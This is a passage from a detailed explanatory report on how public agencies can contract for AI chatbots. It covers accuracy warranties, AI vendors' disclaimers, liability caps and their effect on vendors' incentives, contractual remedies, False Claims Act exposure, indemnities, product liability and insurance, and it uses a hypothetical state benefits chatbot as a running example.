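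The promises also differ in what the agency must prove. For an outcome warranty, it needs a batch of graded answers and doesn't have to explain the errors. For a process warranty, it needs the vendor's records, and a vendor that ran its checks on schedule may still win even if the checks were poor. To show that a vendor didn't use reasonable skill, the agency usually needs an expert witness on what competent vendors do, and people haven't been building benefits chatbots long enough to agree on that.

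A documentation warranty promises only that the product will match its documentation, which the vendor writes. If the vendor warns in the user guide that "answers may be inaccurate", a false answer conforms to the documentation. The agency can attach the current documentation, including test results, to the contract so that the vendor can't weaken the warranty by editing a web page.

### What American law adds to the contract

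Most American warranty law comes from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on the sale of goods that every state except Louisiana has enacted. Under section 2-313, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, describing them or showing a sample, if the statement, description or sample becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty". A vendor's claim that its system "gets 95% of SNAP questions right" would probably be an express warranty, while "industry-leading accuracy" is only praise and doesn't create one.

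Most commercial contracts state that the written document is the whole agreement, and courts then usually refuse to enforce earlier promises that it leaves out, such as a figure from a sales presentation. An agency that chose a vendor because of the accuracy stated on its fact sheet should attach the fact sheet to the contract.

Two warranties arise even if the seller doesn't state them. Under section 2-314, a merchant warrants that goods of the kind it deals in are *merchantable*, which mainly means fit for their ordinary purposes. Section 2-315 adds a warranty of *fitness for a particular purpose* when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill to choose them.

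The implied warranty of merchantability would give the agency little protection even if the contract didn't exclude it, because a vendor could argue that a 12% error rate is ordinary for a benefits chatbot. Fitness for purpose gives the agency a better claim, because the vendor chose the model and knew that residents would act on its answers. But under section 2-316, a buyer who examines the goods before contracting gets no implied warranty against defects that the examination should have revealed. If the pre-award test shows that the chatbot has trouble with questions about card expiry, the agency should get an express promise on that topic before it signs.

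Federal buyers have had more help from the standard clause for commercial purchases, FAR 52.212-4, which long required contractors to warrant that items were merchantable and fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. But the clause also gave an attached software licence precedence over that warranty, so a vendor could disclaim the warranty in its licence.

### Whether a hosted chatbot is a good or a service

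Article 2 covers goods, which it defines as movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court held that software was a good and compared a program on a disk to an orchestra's performance on a compact disc. But an Indiana court had treated custom programming as a service in *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986), because the customer was paying for the programmers' skill. Indiana's Supreme Court did the same for the design and hosting of a website in *Conwell v. Gray Loon* (2009).

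A hosted chatbot looks more like the website, since the agency receives no copy and only sends questions to the vendor's computers. The opposing argument is that the agency gets the same functions it would once have bought on a disk, and its rights shouldn't depend on where the program runs. Courts have not settled whether cloud software counts as a good. The 2022 amendments to the code, which many states have enacted, include rules for deals that mix goods with services, but they don't make remote access a good.

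If the chatbot is a service, the law generally implies only reasonable skill. The California Supreme Court explained why in *Gagne v. Bertran* (1954), a case about a soil tester who misjudged the depth of loose fill on a building site. The court held that people who hire an expert can expect competence but not infallibility: "They purchase service, not insurance." Clients can still win if the expert was careless. The Indiana oil company also won its case, because programmers who offer their services implicitly promise the skill of their trade.

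Maryland and Virginia have a statute for software and online information, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act. Under section 404, a merchant who supplies information to a customer in a special relationship of reliance warrants that the information contains no inaccuracy caused by the merchant's lack of reasonable care. For AI answers, this is close to an implied warranty on the process that produced them. But the merchant can exclude the warranty with a written disclaimer that mentions accuracy, and AI vendors' terms routinely include one.

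The classification matters most when the contract doesn't mention warranties, as might happen if a small integrator and a county office sign two pages about price and delivery dates. A vendor's standard terms usually exclude every implied warranty, whichever body of law it comes from.

### Why courts usually uphold disclaimers between businesses

Section 2-316 sets out how sellers can exclude implied warranties. A written exclusion of the merchantability warranty must mention the word "merchantability" and be conspicuous, which is why these passages tend to appear in capitals. An exclusion of the fitness warranty must be written and conspicuous. Expressions like "as is" normally exclude both warranties.

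Courts usually enforce a disclaimer against a business buyer if the disclaimer follows these instructions. A commercial buyer can read the terms, pay more for a warranty, or go elsewhere, and the seller set its price assuming the disclaimer would hold. A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term under section 2-302, but the buyer usually has to show both an unfair bargaining process and harsh terms, and companies rarely can.

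A disclaimer can bind a buyer who never saw it. In *Hou-Tex v. Landmark Graphics* (2000), an oil company drilled a dry well because a bug in a mapping program had misplaced the site. The company's consultant had licensed the program, and the company had no contract with the developer. A Texas appeals court still enforced the developer's disclaimer against the oil company. The benefits agency could be in the same position if it bought a chatbot from an integrator and then tried to sue the model's developer.

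When a disclaimer fails, it is often because of how or when the seller presented it. In *Sierra Diesel v. Burroughs* (1989), the court did not enforce a disclaimer against a small repair firm because it was not conspicuous, and it treated the seller's letter about what the computer would do as an express warranty. In *Step-Saver v. Wyse* (1991), the disclaimer was printed on the software's packaging, and the court did not enforce it because the parties had already made their contract. A general disclaimer also can't cancel an express warranty in the same contract if the two can't be reconciled, which is a good reason to write the error rate into the contract itself.

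English courts have more power over exclusions. The Sale of Goods Act 1979 implies that goods are of satisfactory quality and fit for a purpose the buyer has made known, and the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 implies reasonable care and skill in services. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software made a council overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. One judge, Sir Iain Glidewell, thought that a program without a disk was not goods, but that the common law would still imply a term that it be reasonably fit for its purpose. His remark was not binding, but it would help a council that bought a hosted chatbot under a contract with no disclaimer.

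Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier that uses its own written standard terms has to show that an exclusion is reasonable, even against another business. Suppliers often succeed, as in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), where the Court of Appeal enforced an exclusion because experienced firms of similar bargaining power had negotiated over the contract. But a hotel won in *Kingsway Hall v Red Sky* (2010) because the exclusion was written for buyers who had studied the supplier's documents before buying, and the hotel had not received them.

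This test may not apply to a model developer's British customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, apply Irish law to contracts with customers in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and Californian law to all other contracts.

### What the model providers promise

In its commercial terms, Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to sign and that signing doesn't break its own corporate rules. It supplies the service and its outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are "accurate, complete or error-free". The terms are dated 17 June 2025 and were still current in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, an entry in an archive of online contracts.

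OpenAI offered somewhat more in its services agreement of May 2025. It warranted that the services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", but declined in the next paragraph to guarantee accuracy. It also made the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether an output was accurate and appropriate. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* dates the current agreement 1 January 2026, and its *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) reports that the agreement still disclaimed accuracy in July 2026. A buyer should check that the version it signs still contains the documentation warranty.

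Microsoft's *Online Subscription Agreement* (March 2019, still on its website in September 2026) warrants for one year that installed software will perform substantially as the user documentation describes. For online services, it warrants only that they will meet the service-level agreement, which typically concerns uptime. A chatbot that was always available would satisfy that warranty even if its answers were often wrong. An August 2026 copy of Microsoft's *Product Terms* also makes anyone who builds on the company's AI services responsible for the resulting application.

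Google's terms for early releases are stricter still. A June 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* makes users of the research tool Co-Scientist solely responsible for verifying the accuracy of its output. In 2023 Google Cloud warned that its preview products were not meant for meeting a customer's "regulatory, legal, or other obligations", which would rule out most of a benefits agency's work. Some caution is normal for unfinished products, but Barry finds in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims the accuracy of outputs.

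Under Anthropic's terms, the customer also "must notify its Users" that they should not rely on factual assertions without checking them independently. But residents ask the chatbot because checking the manual is hard. To comply, the agency would have to show everyone a standing notice that doesn't distinguish doubtful answers from solid ones, next to the specific warnings it is paying the vendor to build. The acknowledgement could also weaken a claim for fitness for purpose, since that warranty depends on the buyer's reliance on the seller.

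Government buyers aren't automatically exempt from this duty. A 2025 copy of Anthropic's terms for federal customers, who buy through the reseller Carahsoft, still makes the customer responsible for evaluating outputs and notifying users. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts in which a vendor passes the same warning on to its own customers. Contractors can easily pass on a developer's disclaimer, but they told GSA that they often can't get developers to accept the government's terms.

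The providers ask for human checks on sensitive uses. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, tell users of its healthcare product always to verify what it provides, and make customers responsible for overseeing AI agents in proportion to the possible consequences. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* requires customers to have appropriate human oversight when making decisions that may affect a person's legal or financial position. A chatbot that explains the rule on card expiry probably isn't making such a decision, but one that tells a household it doesn't qualify comes closer, particularly if the household then never applies.

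These documents can also undermine a negotiated warranty. OpenAI's service terms override the customer's main agreement where the two conflict. Anthropic's disclaimer exempts only promises in "these Terms", and its contract supersedes all other understandings about the service. An agency that negotiates a 5% error limit should therefore put it in a signed amendment stating that the limit prevails over the provider's standard terms, including any posted later.

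### How rare the documentation warranty is

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* found that only 17% of AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of cloud software contracts. The paper, published through Stanford's CodeX centre for legal technology, uses data from TermScout, a company that rates how fair technology contracts are.

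Mack describes the AI contracts as "a sampling" but doesn't say how many there were, when they were dated or how TermScout chose them. If there were 30, then 17% would be five contracts, and the true share could plausibly be between 6% and 35%. The gap from 42% would still be too large to attribute to chance if the sample was representative. Of the AI vendors, 88% capped their own liability, compared with 81% for cloud software generally, and 38% capped the customer's, compared with 44%. Chance could explain both of these differences even if the sample had 100 AI contracts. Only 33% of the AI vendors offered an indemnity against third-party intellectual property claims.

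Mack cites the 17% as evidence that few AI vendors warrant performance. The share that promises accuracy is probably even lower, because a vendor can promise that its product conforms to its documentation without promising that the output is accurate. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement would count towards the 17%, although OpenAI disclaims accuracy in it.

Disclaimers are also common outside AI. ConductAtlas found terms of the same general type as OpenAI's on 292 of the 352 online platforms it tracks, including Netflix. AI vendors differ more from other vendors in how rarely they also promise that the product will work as described. This is probably partly because the documentation of ordinary software lists functions anyone can check, such as exporting a report to a spreadsheet, while a language model has few functions that it performs the same way every time.

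### Why a vendor can warrant a rate but not an answer

Vendors argue that they can't warrant a language model's output because it is probabilistic. The same question may get different answers, and nobody knows beforehand which answers will be wrong. Barry accepts that this argument has some force for a consumer chatbot, but much less when a vendor sells the same model at a premium for use in consequential decisions.

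The argument is sound for individual answers. If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month with a true error rate of 4%, a vendor that promised to get every answer right would break its promise about 400 times. But the vendor could fairly safely promise an error rate of at most 5%, which would allow 500 errors a month. If the errors were independent, the monthly total would fall between about 360 and 440 in 19 months out of 20.

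Cloud companies already warrant a rate of this kind when they promise a percentage of uptime without knowing when a server will fail. Uptime is easier to warrant than an error rate because software can measure it automatically. Measuring an error rate requires people to grade answers, and the rate depends on what the customer's users ask.

That dependence gives vendors a better objection. SNAP income limits change every October. Suppose 1,500 of that month's 10,000 questions are about the new limits and the chatbot still quotes the old ones. If it errs on 4% of the rest, its overall error rate is about 18%. If the agency was late in sending the new manual, the vendor would be paying for the agency's delay. To prevent this, the warranty can fix the mix of topics in the graded sample and cover a new rule only from, say, five working days after the agency supplies it.

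The objection is also stronger when it comes from a developer. A developer sells a general model to thousands of customers and hasn't read Missouri's policy manual, so it has no basis for promising an error rate on SNAP. An integrator knows the manual, chooses how the chatbot searches it and can test the result before signing. It would be promising 5% to the agency while receiving the model "as is", and would charge for carrying that risk. (How much the agency could recover after a breach is a separate question, because even a firm warranty may sit beneath a low liability cap.)

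### The Energy Department's process warranty

In its April 2026 clause, the Energy Department avoided the argument about rates by asking for a warranty about process. The contractor warrants that it developed and configured the system using "reasonably designed processes to promote factual, grounded outputs". The named processes are curated data sources, evaluation on appropriate benchmarks, and safeguards against fabricated content.

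If the department had bought the benefits chatbot, the false answer about card expiry would not breach this warranty as long as the vendor had used all three processes. A vendor that had run no benchmark would be in breach even if its chatbot had never made a mistake. The warranty is useful before anything goes wrong, because the department can ask for the benchmark results on the first day of the contract, and a bidder's failure to produce any is a warning sign about its product.

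The warranty has several weak points. It covers how the system "has been developed and configured", so it is doubtful whether it extends to a model that the vendor swaps in a year later. The department did not define an "appropriate" benchmark, so a vendor could offer a high score on a general science test. The warranty also makes a reseller vouch for data that another company selected. Elsewhere, the clause requires the contractor to describe the system's data only where its characteristics are "reasonably knowable", but the warranty has no such limit. A cautious reseller would want the same warranty from the developer, but Anthropic's standard terms do not include one.

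An agency that copied the sentence could fix much of the problem by requiring the vendor to repeat the warranty for each new release and by naming the benchmark, such as a test on the state's own policy manual.

Besides the warranty, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures at no extra cost if the department notifies it of "repeated or systemic" inaccurate outputs, however careful its processes were. The department's officers are also meant to put an accuracy threshold in the work statement. This is effectively a promise about outcomes, so the department may get promises of both careful work and accurate results in one contract. If an officer leaves the threshold out, the department still has the warranty of careful work and the right to corrective measures, but no agreed accuracy level below which the system has failed.

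### What buyers negotiated in 2026

Some buyers do obtain promises about results. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reported in April 2026 that more deals included performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to fix outputs that fall short. The law firm sees these terms mainly where AI performs critical tasks. It notes that vendors are resisting some of them and that thresholds take a long time to write. The firm doesn't count the deals, and its clients are more likely than most buyers to have lawyers negotiating for them.

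A buyer's bargaining power depends heavily on its size. Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, about two years after ChatGPT's launch, said that developers negotiated individually only with their largest customers, usually for a higher price. Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge told Barry that three terms were worth negotiating: an accuracy warranty tailored to the buyer's use, a partial indemnity for losses from serious inaccuracies, and continuing disclosure of known problems. Barry adds that large financial institutions have the power to demand all three, but that most are not using it.

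The benefits agency probably couldn't get a developer to rewrite its standard terms, but it has a better chance with integrators competing for its contract. According to Charkoudian and Tene, buyers often ask vendors to warrant that an AI system is "fit for purpose" and materially free of defects. An integrator might find a 5% limit on a defined test easier to accept, because it can run the test first and know what it is promising. Under a "fit for purpose" warranty, neither side would know whether a chatbot met the standard if it was wrong about card expiry but right about nearly everything else.

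The duty to disclose known problems should be the easiest of Khater's terms for an honest vendor to meet, since it doesn't require the vendor to predict anything. A disclaimer also protects a vendor least when it breaches this duty. Barry notes that contracts can't waive liability for fraud in the United States or Europe. If the vendor's tests had shown that the chatbot misstated the expiry rule, but the vendor told the agency that the tests had found no such problem, an "as is" clause would be a poor defence.

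## Liability caps, indemnities and remedies when an answer is wrong

Even a firm warranty protects the agency only up to the amount the vendor must pay for breaching it. Most AI vendors cap that amount, and the cap also affects how much they will spend on preventing errors.

### How a cap weakens the incentive to prevent errors

Suppose the benefits agency pays $1 million a year for its chatbot, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at that amount. If the chatbot misread the income rules for long enough, the agency would have to reopen thousands of cases, which would cost $20 million. The chance of this is 2% a year. For $150,000 a year, the vendor could add a check that halves the chance to 1%.

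The check would reduce the expected loss by 1% of $20 million, or $200,000 a year, which is more than it costs. But the vendor's liability is capped at $1 million, so the check saves the vendor only 1% of that, or $10,000 a year. A vendor that considered only its liability would skip the check. In general, a fix saves the vendor money only if it costs less than the reduction in probability multiplied by the cap or the loss, whichever is lower.

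| Cap | Vendor's expected payment without the check | With the check | Saving | Does a $150,000 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | No |
| $5 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | No |
| $15 million | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | It breaks even |
| None | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | Yes |

This calculation assumes that both sides know the probabilities, that the vendor cares only about average costs, and that it always pays what it owes. In practice, the agency has to prove a breach. If it could prove one only half the time, the check would save even an uncapped vendor just $100,000, and the vendor would still skip it. An integrator with $3 million in assets can't pay a $15 million claim, so raising its cap above $3 million changes little unless the integrator has insurance.

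The calculation also leaves out renewal and reputation. If the vendor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from the agency and would lose five years of that profit after an accident, the check saves it another $10,000. The check would be justified only if an accident cost the vendor $14 million on top of the capped payment. An integrator with 30 such customers makes $6 million a year from them, so it would have to lose them all for more than two years. That could happen after a public scandal, but it is less likely if the agency settles quietly.

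A vendor has more reason to add the check if it works for many customers. If 30 customers faced the same risk under the same cap, a single $150,000 check would save the vendor $300,000. Caps therefore most discourage fixes that only one customer needs, such as a check against Missouri's policy manual.

The agency could also pay for the check. It bears the $19 million above the cap, so the check is worth $190,000 to it, and it could add $150,000 to the price and still come out ahead. But it has to know that the check exists, so it could ask bidders in the solicitation to list the safeguards they have left out and what each would cost.

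Removing the cap would cost more, because the vendor would pay for the check and face an expected liability of $200,000 instead of $20,000. It would need another $330,000 a year to cover both. The agency's expected loss would fall by $380,000, leaving it $50,000 better off. If the vendor also charged more than $50,000 for taking on the risk of a ruinous claim, the agency would do better to keep the cap and buy the check. Customers can get higher caps by choosing more expensive plans, according to Charkoudian and Tene's article for the IAPP. Morgan Lewis sees sophisticated buyers asking for liability tied to outcomes.

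A high cap may not help if the contract excludes the loss. Vendors typically start by disclaiming or capping indirect and consequential losses, according to Charkoudian and Tene. A vendor could argue that the cost of reopening cases is indirect because it results from what residents did with the answers. The agency can prevent this argument by listing the costs that count as direct, such as staff time, letters to residents and corrected payments.

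### From free correction to termination

Most disputes about wrong answers involve far less than $20 million, and the agency needs remedies it can use without going to court. The table lists six of these remedies in rough order of severity and shows where each appears in the Energy Department's clause.

| Remedy | What it does | In the Energy Department's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Correction at no cost | The vendor repairs the fault at its own expense | After notice of repeated or systemic inaccurate outputs |
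| Service credit | The price falls by a set amount when the system misses a target | Absent |
| Withheld payment | The buyer keeps money back until the vendor fixes the fault | For "affected deliverables", if the vendor misses the cure period |
| Suspension | The buyer switches off all or part of the system | For specific AI functions, if the vendor misses the cure period |
| Poor performance record | The buyer records the failure where other buyers can see it | If the vendor misses the cure period |
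| Termination | The buyer ends the contract | As the rest of the contract provides |

Suppose the department's rebate assistant cites the closed Ohio programme to 60 homeowners in a month. The department can demand a correction, but under the clause both sides must agree on the deadline, so a vendor could insist on three months. The same clause requires the vendor to remedy ideological bias "promptly", and the department could have required the same for false answers.

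If the department reasonably determines that the vendor has "materially failed to comply", it can issue a written notice with a cure period. The vendor must then submit an acceptable plan and carry it out, including any repeat work and extra testing. If the vendor doesn't, the harsher remedies become available.

Non-compliance may be hard to establish, however, because the clause mainly requires careful work rather than accurate results. A vendor that responded to every notice with sensible measures could argue that it had complied, even if the assistant still quoted the closed programme. Officers are meant to set an accuracy threshold in the work statement, but the clause does not include that statement among its material requirements. An officer could fix this by adding the threshold to that list.

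Withholding payment is a powerful remedy because the department already holds the money. It is hard to apply to a subscription, because the answers about Ohio aren't a separate deliverable. The contract could instead let the department withhold a set share of the monthly fee, but this wouldn't work if the department had paid for the year in advance.

Suspending the assistant is the fastest way to protect homeowners, but the clause lists it as a step to take after the cure period. The department could presumably remove the assistant from its website sooner, but might have to keep paying. GSA's final clause is better on this point because, according to Will, it lets the government suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem.

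The performance record could matter more to a vendor than the capped damages, because other federal agencies look at past performance when they choose between bidders. But a vendor with little other federal business may not care about its record.

The benefits agency could add service credits, which the Energy Department left out. Suppose the vendor gave up 10% of its monthly fee for every percentage point by which the error rate exceeded 5%. At an error rate of 8%, the vendor would lose about $25,000 a month, or $300,000 a year, which is enough to justify a $150,000 fix. Credits therefore suit persistent, everyday errors, while the cap matters mainly for rare disasters. But if the agency graded only 200 answers a month, a chatbot with a true error rate of 5% would show 8% or more by chance about one month in twenty, so a quarterly average would be fairer. Vendors also often make credits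 the buyer's only remedy, and the agency should strike out that restriction.

Termination also burdens the agency, which has to find another chatbot and remove the old one. GSA gradually limited how much of the removal cost the vendor must pay. Under the March draft, according to Crowell & Moring, a contractor that lost its contract for breaching the Unbiased AI Principles owed all reasonable decommissioning costs, with no chance to correct the breach first. The June draft added written notice, time to correct the breach and a cap. The law firm PilieroMazza noted that the contracting officer would fill in the cap's percentage. In the final clause, Will reports, GSA fixed the cap at 25% of the affected order.

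If the order is worth $1 million and removing the chatbot costs $400,000, the vendor pays $250,000 and the government pays the rest. The limit covers only removal costs, not the harm from wrong answers. In the earlier calculation, this liability would add at most $2,500 to the vendor's incentive to prevent the accident. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause takes precedence over conflicting vendor terms, so a vendor probably couldn't use a lower cap in its standard terms to avoid paying the 25%.

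### What it means to call a term material

A buyer can usually end a contract only for a serious breach, and the parties may disagree about what is serious. If the contract calls a term material, the buyer can more easily argue that breaching it is serious. OMB advises agencies to label certain requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The federal government can also end most contracts for its own convenience, but then it generally pays for the work done and some of the vendor's costs. Termination for default lets it avoid much of that expense.

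OMB's "material" label seems to apply to the documents a vendor supplies, not to the answers its AI gives. The label covers the requirements "in (a) and (b)", and elsewhere in the same appendix those letters refer to the lists of documents that agencies request. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) reads the passage the same way. On this reading, a vendor that refused to supply a model card would breach a material term, but one whose chatbot invented statistics might not. The Energy Department's clause goes further by making compliance with the principles themselves material and a condition of payment.

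The law firm lists other possible consequences for vendors, including debarment (a ban on receiving federal contracts) and bid protests, in which a losing bidder challenges the award. A competitor that knows the technology could be more likely than the agency to notice an implausible accuracy figure. The firm also mentions the False Claims Act, where "material" has a separate legal meaning.

### Whether a false accuracy figure can be fraud

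The False Claims Act lets the US government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly submits false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share. The contract's cap would not ordinarily limit this liability, because a statute imposes it. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports a $15 million jury verdict, before tripling, against a contractor accused of avoiding payment for lost government property.

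The government must prove that the claim or statement was false, that the defendant knew this, and that the falsehood was material to payment (Fox Rothschild, 2026). The leading case on materiality is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), about a provider that billed Medicaid for care by unqualified staff. The Supreme Court held that leaving out an important breach can make a bill misleading. It also held that requirements are not automatically material "even if they are labeled conditions of payment", according to the syllabus reproduced by FindLaw. Ronald Mann wrote on SCOTUSblog that the falsehood has to be so serious that the government would in fact withhold payment.

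OMB's label is therefore some evidence of materiality, but not conclusive evidence. The agency's later conduct may matter more. If it learned that 12% of answers were wrong and kept paying in full, the vendor could cite those payments as strong evidence that accuracy was not material. Fox Rothschild makes the same argument about recent federal clauses on diversity programmes, which are labelled material under the Act. It expects those labels to fail unless the government also audits contractors and refuses payments. Courts have not yet ruled on this, and their rulings may be inconsistent, since Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro find that *Escobar* still confuses judges and litigants after ten years.

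For language models, the outcome probably depends on what the vendor said and knew. Suppose a contract limits the error rate to 5%. If the vendor's own tests show 12% but it reports 4% and sends a monthly bill, the government has a strong case. If an easy test instead gave 4% and the vendor reported that honestly, the government would have to show that the vendor recklessly disregarded the truth. A chatbot's wrong answer to a resident is not a request for payment, so it is not by itself a false claim.

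*Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) describes several obstacles to False Claims Act cases over AI errors. A contractor can say that nobody understood why the model erred, or blame the official who relied on it. The model may also have changed by trial, so the evidence is gone. On materiality, the paper warns that the government may have implicitly accepted some inaccuracy by buying a technology known to make mistakes.

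A numerical threshold answers much of the last objection, because an agency that agreed to a 5% error rate did not agree to 12%. Dated test reports help with the other objections by showing what the vendor knew and how the system performed at the time. Without a required figure, the Act could discourage vendors from disclosing error rates, because they can avoid stating a false rate by not stating one.

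O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) expects the government to reuse theories from older cases, such as false certifications of cybersecurity. The firm, which defends companies in such cases, also warns that developers that don't sell to the government can be liable for causing a false claim if they know their customer's product is subject to government requirements. A developer that gave an integrator false test results could therefore face a claim even if its standard terms disclaim accuracy. The federal actions over exaggerated AI claims that O'Melveny cites relied on laws other than the False Claims Act. In one, a company paid $1 million over claims that its AI product could make websites comply with accessibility guidelines.

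The False Claims Act can also apply to state purchases. *Escobar* concerned Medicaid, which states run with federal money, and the federal government also pays part of the cost of administering SNAP.

### Why indemnities cover copyright and seldom wrong answers

Charkoudian and Tene report that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI indemnify paying customers mainly against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Customers must meet conditions to be covered, such as following the product instructions exactly. In return, they may have to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from how they use the model.

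Vendors have good reasons to treat copyright claims differently from claims over wrong answers. The developer chose the training data and can add filters that block copied text, so it controls much of the copyright risk. It also wants to run the defence itself, because a ruling against one customer could affect its whole business. Whether a wrong answer does harm depends mostly on the customer. The same invented number might embarrass a marketing team or leave a benefits claimant unable to buy food for a month. If developers also covered harm from wrong answers, customers would have less reason to check answers before relying on them.

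An indemnity is also a poor remedy for wrong answers because it usually covers only third-party claims. If a wrong answer forces the agency to reopen cases, the loss is the agency's own, and it needs a warranty claim to recover it. For claims by residents, the agency could ask the integrator for an indemnity limited to answers that contradict the current manual on a listed topic. The integrator can test for those answers and estimate what the indemnity will cost.

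### Who paid in practice

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information, and that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its website. A tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. No chatbot vendor was a party to the case. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot probably did not use a modern language model, but the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology.

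In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm refunded the last instalment of the roughly A$440,000 the government had paid it to review a system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used a language model. The department said the recommendations were unaffected. The government's position was easier than if it had bought a model instead of advice, because anyone could check that a cited work did not exist without testing hundreds of answers.

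People who rely on wrong advice from a public agency may recover nothing. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. A Navy employee gave him an outdated rule, and he lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. The US Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that the statute did not allow. The same reasoning would apply to advice from a federal chatbot. A Missouri resident who lost $300 in SNAP benefits might be unable to recover them for a similar reason.

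If residents can't sue successfully, the agency has no claim to pass on, and even an unlimited indemnity would cost the vendor nothing. The agency could instead require the vendor to pay a fixed sum to each resident who loses money because of a wrong answer on a listed topic. This would give the vendor a reason to prevent small losses that nobody would take to court.

Public disputes between a buyer and an AI vendor over accuracy are hard to find, even in 2026. The best-known dispute of that year was over permitted uses of the model rather than its accuracy. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls it the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Liability caps may partly explain why public disputes over accuracy are hard to find, since a buyer who can recover only a year's fees has little to gain from suing. Buyers and vendors may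 also be settling privately.

### What European product liability law takes out of the parties' hands

A contract can divide losses between the agency and its vendor, but it can't always remove an injured outsider's rights. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

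No contract term can limit this liability to the injured person. If a health chatbot recommended ten times the correct dose and a patient fell ill, the supplier could not rely on an "as is" clause or a $1 million cap. The patient might also sue the developer, as the maker of a defective component. The supplier and developer could still use their contract to decide which of them ultimately bears the cost.

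The directive would do little for someone who lost benefits. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not for purely financial losses. The agency could not claim under it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025, so claims for financial loss still depend on national law.

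Even if a patient is physically injured, a supplier could dispute whether the directive applies, because its recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The supplier might argue that a wrong dose is only information. The patient would reply that the software's function is to produce reliable answers, so a dangerous answer shows that it is defective. The patient's argument seems stronger, because an e-book reproduces what an author wrote while a chatbot generates the answer itself, but courts have yet to decide.

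### Insurers exclude some AI losses and cover others

A vendor's promise to pay is worth more if insurance backs it, but some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several types of policy, including professional liability. Berkley's exclusion matters more for a benefits chatbot because professional liability policies are the usual cover for bad advice. A vendor may therefore have accepted liability of up to $5 million for errors that its insurance excludes. The agency should ask to see the policy's exclusions as well as the certificate of insurance.

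Insurers worry especially about many claims at once. Car accidents are mostly independent, but thousands of companies may use the same model, and one faulty update could affect them all in the same week.

Other insurers sell cover for AI performance. Munich Re has offered it since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The insurer typically tests the system, agrees on an expected level of performance, and pays if results fall below it. A policy on a chatbot insured at 95% accuracy might pay out if accuracy fell to 85%, but not for the one answer in twenty expected to be wrong. Like the agency, the insurer needs a defined set of questions, a grader and a threshold.

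Performance cover could also restore some of the incentive that the cap removes. If the agency insured the $19 million in losses above the cap, the insurer would expect to pay out $380,000 a year without the vendor's check and $190,000 with it. An insurer that knew about the check could refuse to insure the chatbot without it, or could lower the premium by up to $190,000, which is more than the $150,000 the check costs.

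## Testing and notice when the model changes after signature

Most buyers use a chatbot that runs on the vendor's or developer's computers, so either firm can change it overnight without the buyer installing anything. The results of the benefits agency's acceptance test may soon no longer apply to the version residents use.

### How a chatbot changes after it passes

The developer may release a new version of the model and retire the old one. The integrator may edit the system prompt, add a filter or load a new edition of the policy manual. These changes are usually meant to improve the product, but a model that is better on average can still be worse for the agency. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 correctly answered 59% of a set of questions about public figures, compared with 47% for the older o1. But o3's hallucination rate was 33%, about twice o1's 16%. OpenAI explained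 that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more correct claims and more incorrect ones.

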